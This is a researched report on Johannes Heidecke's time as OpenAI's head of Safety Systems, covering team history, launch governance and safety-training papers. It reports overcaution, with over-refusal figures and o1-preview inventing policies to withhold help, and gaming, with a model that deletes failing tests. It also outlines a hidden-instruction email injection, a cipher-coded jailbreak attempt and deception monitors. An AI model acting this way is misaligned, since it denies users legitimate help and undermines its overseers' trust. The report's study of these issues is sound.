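# Johannes Heidecke as OpenAI's Head of Safety Systems, 2024–2026

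## OpenAI's safety groups and how Heidecke came to lead one

Johannes Heidecke led Safety Systems, the group responsible for the safe deployment of OpenAI's models, from 2024 until July 2026. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, says it aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a way that benefits all of humanity, by which it means autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Safety Systems focused on the models that people were already using or would soon use. It trained them to follow safety rules, tested them before release and built safeguards for them in use.

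### How developers train a chat model, and what can go wrong

A chat model starts out as a predictor of text. Engineers train a neural network on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at guessing the next word or fragment of a word. The resulting model holds a great deal of knowledge, but it may respond to a question with either an answer or more questions, because both patterns occur on the web. It will also continue instructions for making a nerve agent about as readily as a harmless recipe.

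So developers train it further. They collect good answers to sample requests, usually written by people, and train the model to imitate them. Then comes reinforcement learning: the model produces answers, something scores them, and the training software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. People cannot read all the answers that this takes, so a second model often does the scoring. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train this second model, the reward model, to predict the choice. In the standard set-up the reward model gives each answer a number r, and the gap between two numbers fixes the prediction:

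P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

With equal scores, the prediction is an even split. A one-point lead raises it to about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead to about 88. The chat model is then trained on these scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, because without it, training tends to produce odd answers that the reward model overrates.

The penalty only softens that problem, because the score is an imperfect measure of what people want. If raters like confident answers, the model becomes more confident, whether or not it is right. If they mark down every answer that mentions poisons, the model will turn away a parent who asks whether a swallowed berry is dangerous. Researchers call this over-refusal, and it makes the number of refusals a poor measure of a model's safety training. A model that declined every request would get full marks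 on a test made up of harmful ones. Testers need at least two figures, how often the model declines requests it should decline and how often it answers those it should answer.

Misuse occurs when a person uses a working model to cause harm. Goldman's examples include writing malware and getting instructions for making bioweapons. Misalignment occurs when the model pursues something that its developers or users did not intend. For example, a programmer might ask a model to make some failing software tests pass, and the model might delete the tests. A filter that looks for dangerous requests would not catch this because the request was harmless, so safeguards against misuse can work well without reducing misalignment.

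OpenAI releases most major models with a system card, a report that describes the model's safety tests and safeguards. The company chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results, but the card contains measurements that outsiders could not otherwise get.

### The three groups of 2023 and what became of them

Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023, and the company eventually stopped looking for a replacement. By December, it was describing its safety work as divided among three groups, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team*, a news brief that draws on reporting by The Information and a company blog post. Safety Systems handled the safe deployment of advanced models. Superalignment worked on how to align future AI more intelligent than people. Preparedness assessed the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose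 models on which products are built, with a particular focus on catastrophic harm.

The December account seems to describe groups that had formed over the course of 2023, rather than one department split in three. According to 凤凰网's Chinese profile of Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, *裸辞48小时后，北大才女翁荔入职OpenAI* (2026), she built Safety Systems from scratch after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Superalignment was announced separately that year, with a pledge of 20 per cent of the company's computing power, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* recounts.

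Research on present models also overlapped with research on future ones. Goldman points out that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models came from people working on AGI safety. So when OpenAI closed a team concerned with the far future, Safety Systems could lose a source of methods as well as some colleagues.

Superalignment was the first of OpenAI's safety groups to close. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the team was supposed to work out in under four years how to make superintelligent systems safe. In May 2024, less than a year after the team was formed, its two leaders, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI dissolved it. In a public explanation of his resignation, quoted by Fortune (2024), Leike wrote that "safety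 culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership over the company's core priorities for quite some time.

It is less clear how much research ended with the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April 2024, told Goldman that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and only about 16 by August. This is one former employee's count, it covers more than Superalignment, and Kokotajlo was by then a public critic of the company. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its safety record, but did not dispute the figure in the remarks Goldman quotes. Kokotajlo also said some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

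The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage had advised OpenAI's executives on AI policy. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported his exit as one more in a series of departures.

The Mission Alignment team was about a month old at that point. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced on 25 September 2024 that the researcher Joshua Achiam would lead it, the same day the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said she was leaving. The team had seven employees. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its purpose as promoting the company's stated mission. That is a different job from technical research on superintelligence, so The Next Web's description of the team as Superalignment's successor seems generous. By February 2026, after 16 months, OpenAI had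 disbanded the team, moved its seven employees to other teams and given Achiam the title of chief futurist.

Preparedness survived as a team inside Safety Systems, and alignment research continued in the research organisation under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment. But the closures removed several teams whose ongoing job was to think beyond the next release, and they explain much of the press's suspicion of later changes.

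### Heidecke's path to the post

Little is documented about Heidecke's career before OpenAI. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on risks to humanity's long-run prospects, lists a $25,000 grant to a Johannes Heidecke in *April 2019* (2019). He applied on behalf of AI Safety Camp, a programme for people trying to get into alignment research. Participants worked online for several weeks in small groups, each with a tightly defined research question, and then met in person for nine days. In the application, he wrote that he had been the main organiser of the second camp, and that he was advising the team behind the third, near Madrid, and organising its funding. He argued that the field lacked people, but established researchers had no time to supervise the many students who wanted to enter it.

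Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the grant for the fund, called it a good bet but had reservations. He had heard good reports from participants but was not sure he had seen significant results from earlier camps, and he worried that personal conflict at a long residential event could do real damage.

The name and the field suggest that this is probably the same man, but neither Wired's nor Engadget's report on his departure mentions the camp. If it is him, he was working on alignment at least two years before he joined OpenAI and well before ChatGPT existed, and he came to it through a community that worried mainly about the long-term danger from very capable AI.

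Heidecke's years at OpenAI are better documented, at least in outline. Zeff (2026), who broke the news of his departure in Wired's *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, says that Heidecke joined in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and became head of Safety Systems in 2024. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* gives the same starting year, citing his LinkedIn profile.

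Weng joined OpenAI in 2018 and worked on robotics, where her team spent two years training a mechanical hand to solve a Rubik's cube. In 2021 she helped set up the company's applied research team. Safety Systems came next, and it had more than 80 people by the time she left, according to 凤凰网. Heidecke had not designed the organisation he inherited.

The month in which Heidecke took over the group is hard to pin down. Zeff writes that he did so after Weng left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, with other OpenAI researchers. Read literally, that means some time in the six weeks or so after 15 November 2024, which News Minimalist's *OpenAI safety researcher Lilian Weng announces departure after seven years*, a summary of a TechCrunch report from the week before, gives as her last day. But the same summary says Weng had been vice-president of research and safety since August,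 and 凤凰网 also dates her promotion to August. She may well have handed over the group then and spent her last three months at OpenAI as Heidecke's boss.

The remaining evidence on when Heidecke took over is mixed. The Next Web gives him "two years" in the post, which fits August 2024 (23 months before his exit) better than late November (under 20), though the figure may be rounded. In favor of the later date, OpenAI was still working on a transition plan to fill Weng's role in November, and the summary of the TechCrunch report still refers to the 80-odd people as her team. Both details would make sense if she ran the group until she left, but also if the role to be filled was her vice-presidency. Singapore Conference on AI's *Johannes Heidecke* (2025), on a Singapore government site, listed him as Head of Safety Systems by 26 April 2025. The evidence places his appointment between August and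 December 2024 but does not narrow it further.

The possible dates for when Heidecke took over the group are a few months apart. Which one is right determines whether he led the group when it handled the safety work for o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, released in September 2024. He was at the company either way, but the date affects who gets credit and blame for that work.

When Heidecke left in 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Glaese and made her vice-president of research and safety, a title Weng had held in 2024. The Next Web called this "a newly created role". The title was not new, but the responsibilities may have been, since Glaese was already head of alignment and took on the safety teams as well. Zeff more carefully described it only as an expanded role.

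Weng returned to OpenAI in the month that Heidecke left. In late July 2026 she stepped down from Thinking Machines Lab, citing stress and repeated illness, and OpenAI confirmed a day later that she was coming back. She did not rejoin her old group. Constantin (2026) reports in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* that her new work was on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones.

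### The evidence on his tenure

The date of Heidecke's appointment has to be pieced together from press summaries, and his part in particular decisions will be harder still to establish. The public evidence consists of company documents, published experiments, tests of models before release, failures that came to light in use, and the testimony of people involved. A research paper that lists Heidecke as an author connects him to a method but seldom shows which part was his. System cards describe work by his group and by others, in wording that OpenAI approved. A failure in use may result from the training, the safeguards, or a launch decision that Safety Systems did not make. Testimony, such as a staff memo or a resignation post, is often the only evidence of how the company reached a decision, but it usually comes from people who had a stake in that decision.

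## What the Safety Systems group was responsible for

A set of OpenAI job advertisements is the best public guide to how Safety Systems worked. Most open with a short description of the hiring team, then list the duties. OpenAI wrote them to attract applicants, so they describe the work the company wanted done and leave out whatever was going badly. But they are specific about which team did what, and OpenAI's published safety policies show who made the decisions.

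### The teams

A user who asks ChatGPT how a particular virus became better at infecting human cells is probably a student, but could be planning an attack. The Model Policy team decided how the model should handle such questions. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*, a job posting for a specialist in biological and chemical risk, describes the central problem as where legitimate science ends and help with misuse begins. The specialist uses the answer to build a taxonomy of the kinds of request and the risk each carries, which then shapes the training data, tests and monitoring. The team also covered mental health, teenagers' safety, and models that handle more than text.

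Safety Research worked to make models behave safely and reliably. Candidates for OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* role needed experience in areas such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (the scoring method described earlier) and adversarial training, in which researchers attack a model and then train it to withstand the attacks. In more exploratory work, the team sought tests that could detect misalignment or "inner goals" in a model, and better ways for people to oversee long-running tasks.

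Most safety training happens after a model has learnt to predict text, but the Pretraining Safety team tried to start sooner. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*, the team looked for unsafe behaviour as it first emerged, so that staff could assess a risk before a full training run finished. It also worked on the choice of training text. For instance, leaving out certain laboratory protocols might reduce the dangerous knowledge that a later team has to suppress.

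Safety Oversight built monitors, AI models that watch for misuse and misalignment in other models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety Oversight* also lists red-teaming among the duties, which here meant attacking the whole chain of safeguards, not just the model, to find weak points. Safety Engineering made the internal software that the other teams used. Its engineers built tools for labelling data and reviewing cases where a model had failed, with particular attention to mental health. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* lists shorter repair times as one of the aims.

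Agent Safety dealt with models that act on their own over many steps. Its staff collected real failures and turned them into training material to make the next model less likely to repeat them, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*. They also worked on mechanisms to block an agent's harmful actions while still allowing useful ones.

Preparedness handled extreme risks. OpenAI's job listing *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* described a role writing threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system could lead to a disaster such as a biological attack or a loss of human control. The threat modeller would then work with the biology and cybersecurity leads to estimate how much risk remained once safeguards were in place. Preparedness also set targets for safeguards but depended on other staff to help meet them. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*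 advertised a job developing new safeguards with techniques such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

An eighth function, programme management, kept track of safety reviews as products approached release.

Only some of this can be firmly dated to Heidecke's tenure. The dates below are when postings are known to have been online.

| Team | Posting online | Existed under Heidecke? |
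|---|---|---|
| Safety Research | June 2026 | Yes |
| Pretraining Safety | June 2026 | Yes |
| Programme management | June 2026 | Yes |
| Preparedness | December 2025 to August 2026 | Yes |
| Model Policy | November 2026, already closed | Yes, from reports about its founder |
| Safety Engineering | August 2026 | Probably |
| Safety Oversight | October 2026 | Probably |
| Agent Safety | September 2026 | Uncertain |

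Someone in the group was very likely building monitors and internal tools before July 2026, whatever the team was called, because both are basic parts of the job. It is less clear whether the Agent Safety team existed by then. Its job posting was online two months after Heidecke left, and the posting's emphasis on learning from real incidents would fit a team that OpenAI set up, or at least reshaped, after its agents misbehaved that summer.

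### From early scoping to post-launch review

OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* comes closest to describing how a launch went through the group. The programme manager tracks "risk tables, mitigations, monitoring plans, and decision points" from early scoping to post-launch review. OpenAI does not define these terms, but an invented example can illustrate them.

Suppose a product team wants to release a model that can read a user's email and act on it. At early scoping, staff list what could go wrong. The risk table might include an incoming email with hidden instructions to forward private messages to a stranger. It would also list the mitigations for that risk, such as training the model to ignore instructions in emails and making it ask the user before it sends anything. The monitoring plan covers what staff will watch after release, such as a sudden rise in forwarded messages. At each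 decision point, someone judges whether the mitigations are good enough to launch. After release, staff compare what happened with what they expected and apply the corrections to the next product.

The programme manager gathered input from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff, and also ran the programme for managing incidents. The posting was for someone to "streamline" the review, which suggests that the process had become unwieldy. In April 2025, a former employee had written to Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter on AI, that safety procedures were so siloed it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. The source is anonymous and may have been describing a period before Heidecke's time, but the complaint concerns the kind of record that a programme manager keeps.

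The most capable models also went through a more formal review. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the written policy on catastrophic risks, staff run automated tests before release, compile the results in a Capabilities Report, and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from across the company. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

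If the model has crossed a threshold, the committee also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The committee may then recommend release, request more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited launch. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

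Safety Systems produced much of the evidence, the Safety Advisory Group advised, and the leadership decided. Press accounts have sometimes given Safety Systems more authority. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) lists determining when a model needs further safeguards or restrictions among the duties of the head of Preparedness. OpenAI's job posting, *Head of Preparedness*, instead describes the role as guiding the interpretation of test results and making sure they "directly inform launch decisions". TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes the Preparedness team as having been responsible for deciding whether a model had reached a critical threshold, but that decision formally belonged to the Safety Advisory Group. The framework does not name the advisory group's members, so Heidecke may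 or may not have been one of them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, describes a separate plan for responding to AI safety incidents after release. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or journalists. Staff judge how serious the incident is, look for the root cause, contain the damage and determine whether the law requires them to report it.

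There is some evidence that reviews delayed launches. The board committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs it, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had the same effect many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, found the testimony encouraging but pointed out that the public knows little about when or why the committee stepped in. How the delays reflect on Heidecke depends heavily on whether the committee was acting on a warning from Safety Systems or was unconvinced by the group's assurances.

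### Turnover among the team leaders

The Preparedness team changed leaders often. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, led it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning. His new work still involved safety, according to Fortune (2025). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, managed the team day to day. SiliconANGLE reports that Weng also oversaw the work in this period.

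An unnamed former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one person's opinion about the months before Heidecke took charge, but if it is right, the job he inherited came with less influence than the title suggests.

Candela stepped down around late March 2025. He announced it about three weeks later on LinkedIn, describing himself as an intern on a team applying AI to health care. An OpenAI spokesperson then told Obsolete that the company had recently reorganised its safety work. It had put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group and divided the Preparedness work among several teams, which covered areas such as capabilities, evaluations and mitigations. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the advisory group for two months.

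The spokesperson said Agarwal in effect led all of the governance work, including decisions about which mitigations a model needed. So in the spring of 2025, Agarwal, not Heidecke, had the most say below the company's leadership over whether safeguards were sufficient. The committee's leadership rotates in one-year terms, so someone else may have been chair by 2026.

Preparedness had no dedicated head for about ten months. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised the post at a base salary of $555,000, which attracted much press attention, although the technical lead in Safety Research could earn as much. The new head would lead a "small, high-impact team" and own the company's entire preparedness strategy. Tang's *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* reported that Altman announced on 3 February 2026 that the job had gone to Dylan Scandinaro, from an AI safety team at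 the rival developer Anthropic. Altman called him "by far the best candidate". The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quoted Scandinaro as writing that there was a lot of work to do and not much time to do it. By August he had moved to work on AI that improves itself, amid a dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded the team.

Heidecke was clearly responsible for Preparedness for about the last seven months of his tenure, and probably before that. The December 2025 advertisement places the head of Preparedness within Safety Systems, but in February 2025 OpenAI still listed the preparedness team separately from its safety and alignment research teams.

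Andrea Vallone, who founded and led Model Policy, left during the same search, and her team then reported directly to Heidecke. She had spent three years at OpenAI and contributed to GPT-4, GPT-5 and the reasoning models. In her last year she led research on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental illness. The Decoder reported that by January 2026 she had joined Anthropic to work under Jan Leike, the former head of Superalignment.

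For some weeks around the turn of the year, two of Heidecke's most important teams had no permanent head. Model Policy wrote the rules for sensitive conversations, and the other team assessed catastrophic risks. Heidecke's judgement probably mattered more than usual during this period, at least in Model Policy, where there was no manager between him and the people writing the rules.

### The people above Heidecke

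At some point after Weng left, Altman began overseeing the safety teams directly. Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati reported in The Information that in March 2026 he told staff he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale".

The safety teams moved under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, who then oversaw both research on new models and the group that tested them and built their safeguards. The July merger under Glaese added a layer of management between Chen and the head of Safety Systems.

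The March and July changes both brought safety closer to research. Heidecke worked under the March arrangement for about four months and left after the July change. It is unclear how closely Altman had supervised the safety teams before March. Direct oversight by a chief executive could mean reading every safety report or meeting the head of the group once a month.

### Where the group's work ended

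A single misuse case could involve several parts of OpenAI. If someone tries to get instructions for a nerve agent from ChatGPT, whether the model refuses depends mainly on Safety Systems, which wrote the rule and trained the model to follow it. Other staff decide whether the person keeps the account. In the 2025 update on its commitments, OpenAI calls them platform safety teams and says they set usage policies, monitor use and take enforcement action. Its job postings use names such as Integrity and trust and safety for similar work. The two sides depended on each other, since Safety Oversight built monitors that could flag a user, and the enforcement teams passed what they learned back to the people training the models.

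Security was also separate. The company's information security programme protects the model's weights from theft by controlling access to them, encrypting them and monitoring the systems that hold them. The Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for more dangerous models, so Preparedness could help define what was needed without building it. If an agent breaks out of a test environment, the teams' names don't show who is responsible, because a safety team may own the test and engineers elsewhere may own the environment, while the agent's behaviour is a matter of alignment.

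The line between Safety Systems and the alignment teams was the least clear. The Safety Research posting treats "related alignment teams" as outside partners, yet Safety Research and Safety Oversight were both responsible for detecting misalignment. The difference seems to have been partly one of emphasis, with Safety Systems more closely tied to models that were about to ship. The posting also refers to "the rest of the research organization", as though Safety Research already belonged to it. The merger in July may have changed less for the people doing the work than the headlines suggested.

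### Telling Heidecke's work from his group's

As head of the group, Heidecke can reasonably take credit or blame for its priorities, its managers and the quality of the evidence it sent to the Safety Advisory Group. His personal share of either is easiest to see in the months when Model Policy reported directly to him. Rules, training methods and monitors were usually the group's work, and much of that work began under Weng or Vallone. OpenAI's leadership set release dates and made final launch decisions, even when Safety Systems had done all the testing.

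Judging how well Heidecke ran the group would also require knowing what resources he had, which is hard to tell from the postings. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to The Information's chart of the company's leaders. The 80-odd people in Safety Systems during Weng's last months would be less than 2 per cent of that, but the group had probably grown by then. If a test wasn't thorough or a safeguard came late, the cause might have been a poor decision by Heidecke or too few people.

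The advertisements list salaries, from $162,000 a year at the bottom of the programme manager's range to $555,000 for the head of Preparedness, but no other sums of money. They do not mention computing power, which safety researchers need to train and test models. Even a public promise of computing power would be weak evidence that the group received it, because Obsolete cites an earlier Fortune report that Superalignment never received what OpenAI had pledged to it.

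The postings also don't give anyone in Safety Systems a veto over a launch. The programme manager tracks decision points, and the head of Preparedness makes sure test results reach the people who decide. Heidecke may have had more influence in practice. A head of safety without formal power to stop a release can sometimes do so by telling the chief executive that the model is not ready, and a job posting would not mention that kind of influence.

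## Experiments in training models to follow safety rules

Three OpenAI papers describe methods for training models to respond to risky requests: rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment, both from 2024, and safe completions, from August 2025. The methods are meant to ease the trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

Heidecke's name becomes less prominent from one paper to the next. He is third of ten authors on the rule-based rewards paper, thirteenth of fifteen on the deliberative alignment paper, and appears only in the acknowledgements of the safe completions paper, with 27 other people. This would fit a move from research into management. Andrea Vallone, who founded Model Policy, and the researchers Alec Helyar and Alex Beutel co-wrote all three papers.

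### Rule-based rewards

People's ratings of a model's answers reflect their own habits. In one OpenAI experiment, some raters favoured answers that gave users in distress the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting such a bias or changing the rules can mean collecting the ratings again. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) replaced most of this human work with a model that checks answers against written rules.

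The researchers started from a simplified policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, which assigns one of three responses to each kind of request. The model should refuse a request for malware briefly and without a lecture. It should decline to give methods of self-harm while acknowledging how the person feels. It should comply with requests that only sound alarming, such as a request to classify a piece of hate speech.

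Models are unreliable when they have to judge an answer against a long policy all at once. Mu and colleagues therefore broke the policy into propositions, short statements that are either true or false of an answer. One proposition is that the answer contains a short apology, another that it criticises the user's morals. A grader model reads the request and the answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Some of these probabilities also combine into overall grades, such as "ideal". The training software multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to the ordinary reward model's score:

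R_total = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here R_rm is the reward model's score, each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, and each w is the weight on that probability, typically positive for a good quality and negative for a bad one. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual, with R_total as the score. In the main experiments the reward model was trained only on comparisons of helpfulness that included no unsafe requests, so it had not been trained to score a refusal above working malware.

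The researchers could have set the weights by hand, and they tried that too, but it generally led to more over-refusal. Their main method was to fit the weights to examples. For each request they had a model write four answers of known quality. Where the right response was a refusal, for instance, the four might be a clean refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgemental tone, and an answer with the forbidden content. The policy determines how the four should rank. A program then searches for weights that reproduce the ranking, by minimising the average of this loss over all pairs of answers:

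loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer))

The loss is zero when the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one, and it grows as that margin shrinks or turns negative. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes.

This can reverse a ranking. In an example with invented numbers, a user asks for a program that steals passwords, and the rule score uses three propositions: the answer refuses (weight +1), it is judgemental (−0.5), and it complies (−2).

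| Answer (invented numbers) | Reward model | Refuses | Judgemental | Complies | Rule score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working malware | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | −1.85 | 0.15 |
| Polite refusal | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| Rude refusal | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The reward model alone scores the malware 1.5 points higher than the polite refusal. The rule score for the polite refusal is 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.10 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.80, and for the malware it is 0.05 − 2 × 0.95 = −1.85. With the rule scores added, the polite refusal leads by 1.15 points, and the pair contributes nothing to the loss.

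The polite refusal scores only half a point higher than the rude one, so that pair has a loss of 0.5. Fitting that pair alone would move the weight on judgemental language from −0.5 to about −1.1. But the rude refusal would then score barely higher than the malware, so the program would also have to lower the weight on compliance.

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. The first was trained only to be helpful. The second also learnt from human safety data, for which experienced annotators wrote or chose ideal answers to the safety requests and rated other answers from 1 to 7. The third used rule-based rewards, which required people to label only 518 answers so that the team could tune the grader's instructions. Researchers on the team then judged the models' answers to 353 requests, 283 of them harmless, without knowing which model had written each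 answer.

| Training | Answers with no unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human safety data gave no unsafe answers but refused about 15 per cent of harmless requests, while the rule-trained model refused 3 per cent. The rule-trained model also did best in an automated test on other requests, with a combined score of 94.4, against 92.1 for the model trained for helpfulness and 91.1 for the one trained on human data. Scores on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

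The safety column overstates how safe the helpfulness-only model was, because it includes answers to harmless questions, which are seldom dangerous. When Mu and colleagues used only unsafe requests, 790 of them from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the helpfulness-only model avoided unsafe content just 69 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the rule-trained model and 99.8 per cent for the one trained on human data. Rule-based rewards therefore eliminated most of the unsafe answers, but the rule-trained model still produced unsafe content about 4 per cent of the time, some twenty times as often as the model trained on human data.

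Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the subject. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, 2ab/(a + b), which gives safety and helpfulness equal weight. That may be about right for crude jokes, but few people would accept a 4 per cent failure rate on nerve agents in exchange for fewer needless refusals.

The human-data model was also at a slight disadvantage because of flaws in its training data. Its first version refused every harmless request in the test, and so got a perfect score for safety. The researchers traced the problem to the annotators' instructions, which required too few examples of bad refusals. Only a third of the harmless requests came with one, so the reward model learnt that refusing was nearly as good as helping. Safety data made up just 1 per cent of the reward model's training data, but that was enough to cause the problem. The team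 added refusals as bad examples and retrained the model, and the table shows the retrained version. Better data might have improved it further. The episode still gives some support to using rules, because a rule against needless refusals takes effect at once, while a gap in human data may not show up until training is over.

Another experiment showed that a trade-off between safety and helpfulness remained. When the researchers changed the ratio of requests the model should refuse to requests it should answer, it became either safer and less helpful or more helpful and less safe. Someone still has to choose the balance, and the formula doesn't specify who.

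Rule-based rewards also need a good grader. On the hand-labelled answers, the largest grader judged the propositions correctly about 94 per cent of the time, and the smallest only 44 per cent. The automated safety test used the same propositions as the training and could share the grader's mistakes, so the human ratings matter more. The method works best when a rule is easy to check, such as whether an answer contains an apology. It is much harder to judge whether a page of chemistry would help someone make a weapon.

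Mu and colleagues published their code and example data. They describe the setting as a production chatbot but do not name any released model they trained this way. The experiments also used a simplified example policy, so the scores don't measure what ChatGPT users saw in 2024.

### Deliberative alignment

With rule-based rewards, the written rules affect only the score, so the model never sees them during training and has to infer them from what earns a reward. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, published on 20 December 2024, lists Melody Guan as the first author. Its co-authors include Saachi Jain, Vallone, Heidecke and Mia Glaese, who took over the safety teams in 2026.

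The method needs a reasoning model, one that writes out a chain of thought, its working, before it gives an answer. OpenAI started with a model that it had trained to reason and be helpful, but without any safety data. Training then went as follows:

1. Staff take a set of requests, each labelled with a safety category such as illicit behaviour or self-harm.
2. They put the rules for that category in front of the model, along with the request. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, then an answer.
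3. A judge model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and the weak ones are dropped.
4. Staff delete the rules from the examples that remain, leaving the request, the chain of thought and the answer.
5. The model trains on imitating these examples.
6. In reinforcement learning, the model answers further requests without the rules, and the judge scores it against them.

The method works because the rules are deleted from the training examples. If the rules stayed in, the model could learn to look them up, and OpenAI would have to supply them with every request. Without them, the model can reproduce the chain of thought only if it has learnt their content. Researchers call this context distillation.

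People write the rules and check the finished model, but no person writes or rates an answer at any stage of this training. Guan and colleagues argue in the full paper that training without human answers or ratings will matter more as models improve, because fewer people will be qualified to rate what the models produce.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request to o1, its reasoning model of late 2024. The user wrote in a simple letter-substitution code, so a filter that looked for suspicious words would have found none. The user also told the model not to reveal the decoded message, which asked how a pornographic website could take payments that the police could not trace. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, noted that the user was trying to trick it, compared the request with the policy on helping people break the law, and refused.

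OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) has figures for both sides of the trade-off. GPT-4o was the company's main model without this kind of reasoning, and o1-preview was the early version of o1. These models are now several generations old.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder harmful requests: no unsafe answer | 71.3% | 93.4% | 92% |
| Toxic WildChat conversations: no unsafe answer | 94.5% | 97.1% | 98% |
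| Standard harmless requests: answered | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| XSTest, harmless questions that sound dangerous: answered | 92.4% | 97.6% | 94% |

XSTest includes harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. On these four tests, o1 was better than GPT-4o at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, which a model cannot achieve just by becoming more or less cautious. It improved most clearly on the harder harmful requests, where unsafe answers fell from about 29 per cent to 8. o1 also resisted hostile prompts better.

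Results were more mixed on requests that combined text with an image. GPT-4o answered only 48 per cent of the harmless ones, while o1 answered 96 per cent. But the share of answers without unsafe content fell from 99 per cent to 96. Most users would probably accept that trade-off.

These comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment. Compared with GPT-4o, o1 had different training and far more practice at reasoning, which might have helped it handle borderline requests better even with the older kind of safety training. Guan and colleagues also ran experiments that left out parts of the training. They found that imitating the chains of thought gave the model a strong start and that reinforcement learning refined its reasoning about safety. These experiments are better evidence that the training itself had an effect, although they came from the company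 that developed the method.

Later work on open models somewhat supports using both stages. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that safety training by imitation alone could damage a model's reasoning, depending on the quality of the examples, while reinforcement learning made models safer in nearly all the risk categories tested.

A model trained to recall safety rules can also get them wrong. To look for deception, OpenAI had another model read o1-preview's chains of thought on about 100,000 artificial requests. In 91 cases, fewer than one in a thousand, o1-preview had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. The monitor was built to catch deception, so it may have missed other needless refusals. In a similar case, someone applying to a Chinese university asked o1 for help with a study plan, and the model refused after reasoning that this might count as academic cheating, or "doping".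 Refusing because of a made-up policy is a new kind of over-refusal, and deliberative alignment may well encourage it, since the model has been rewarded for citing rules.

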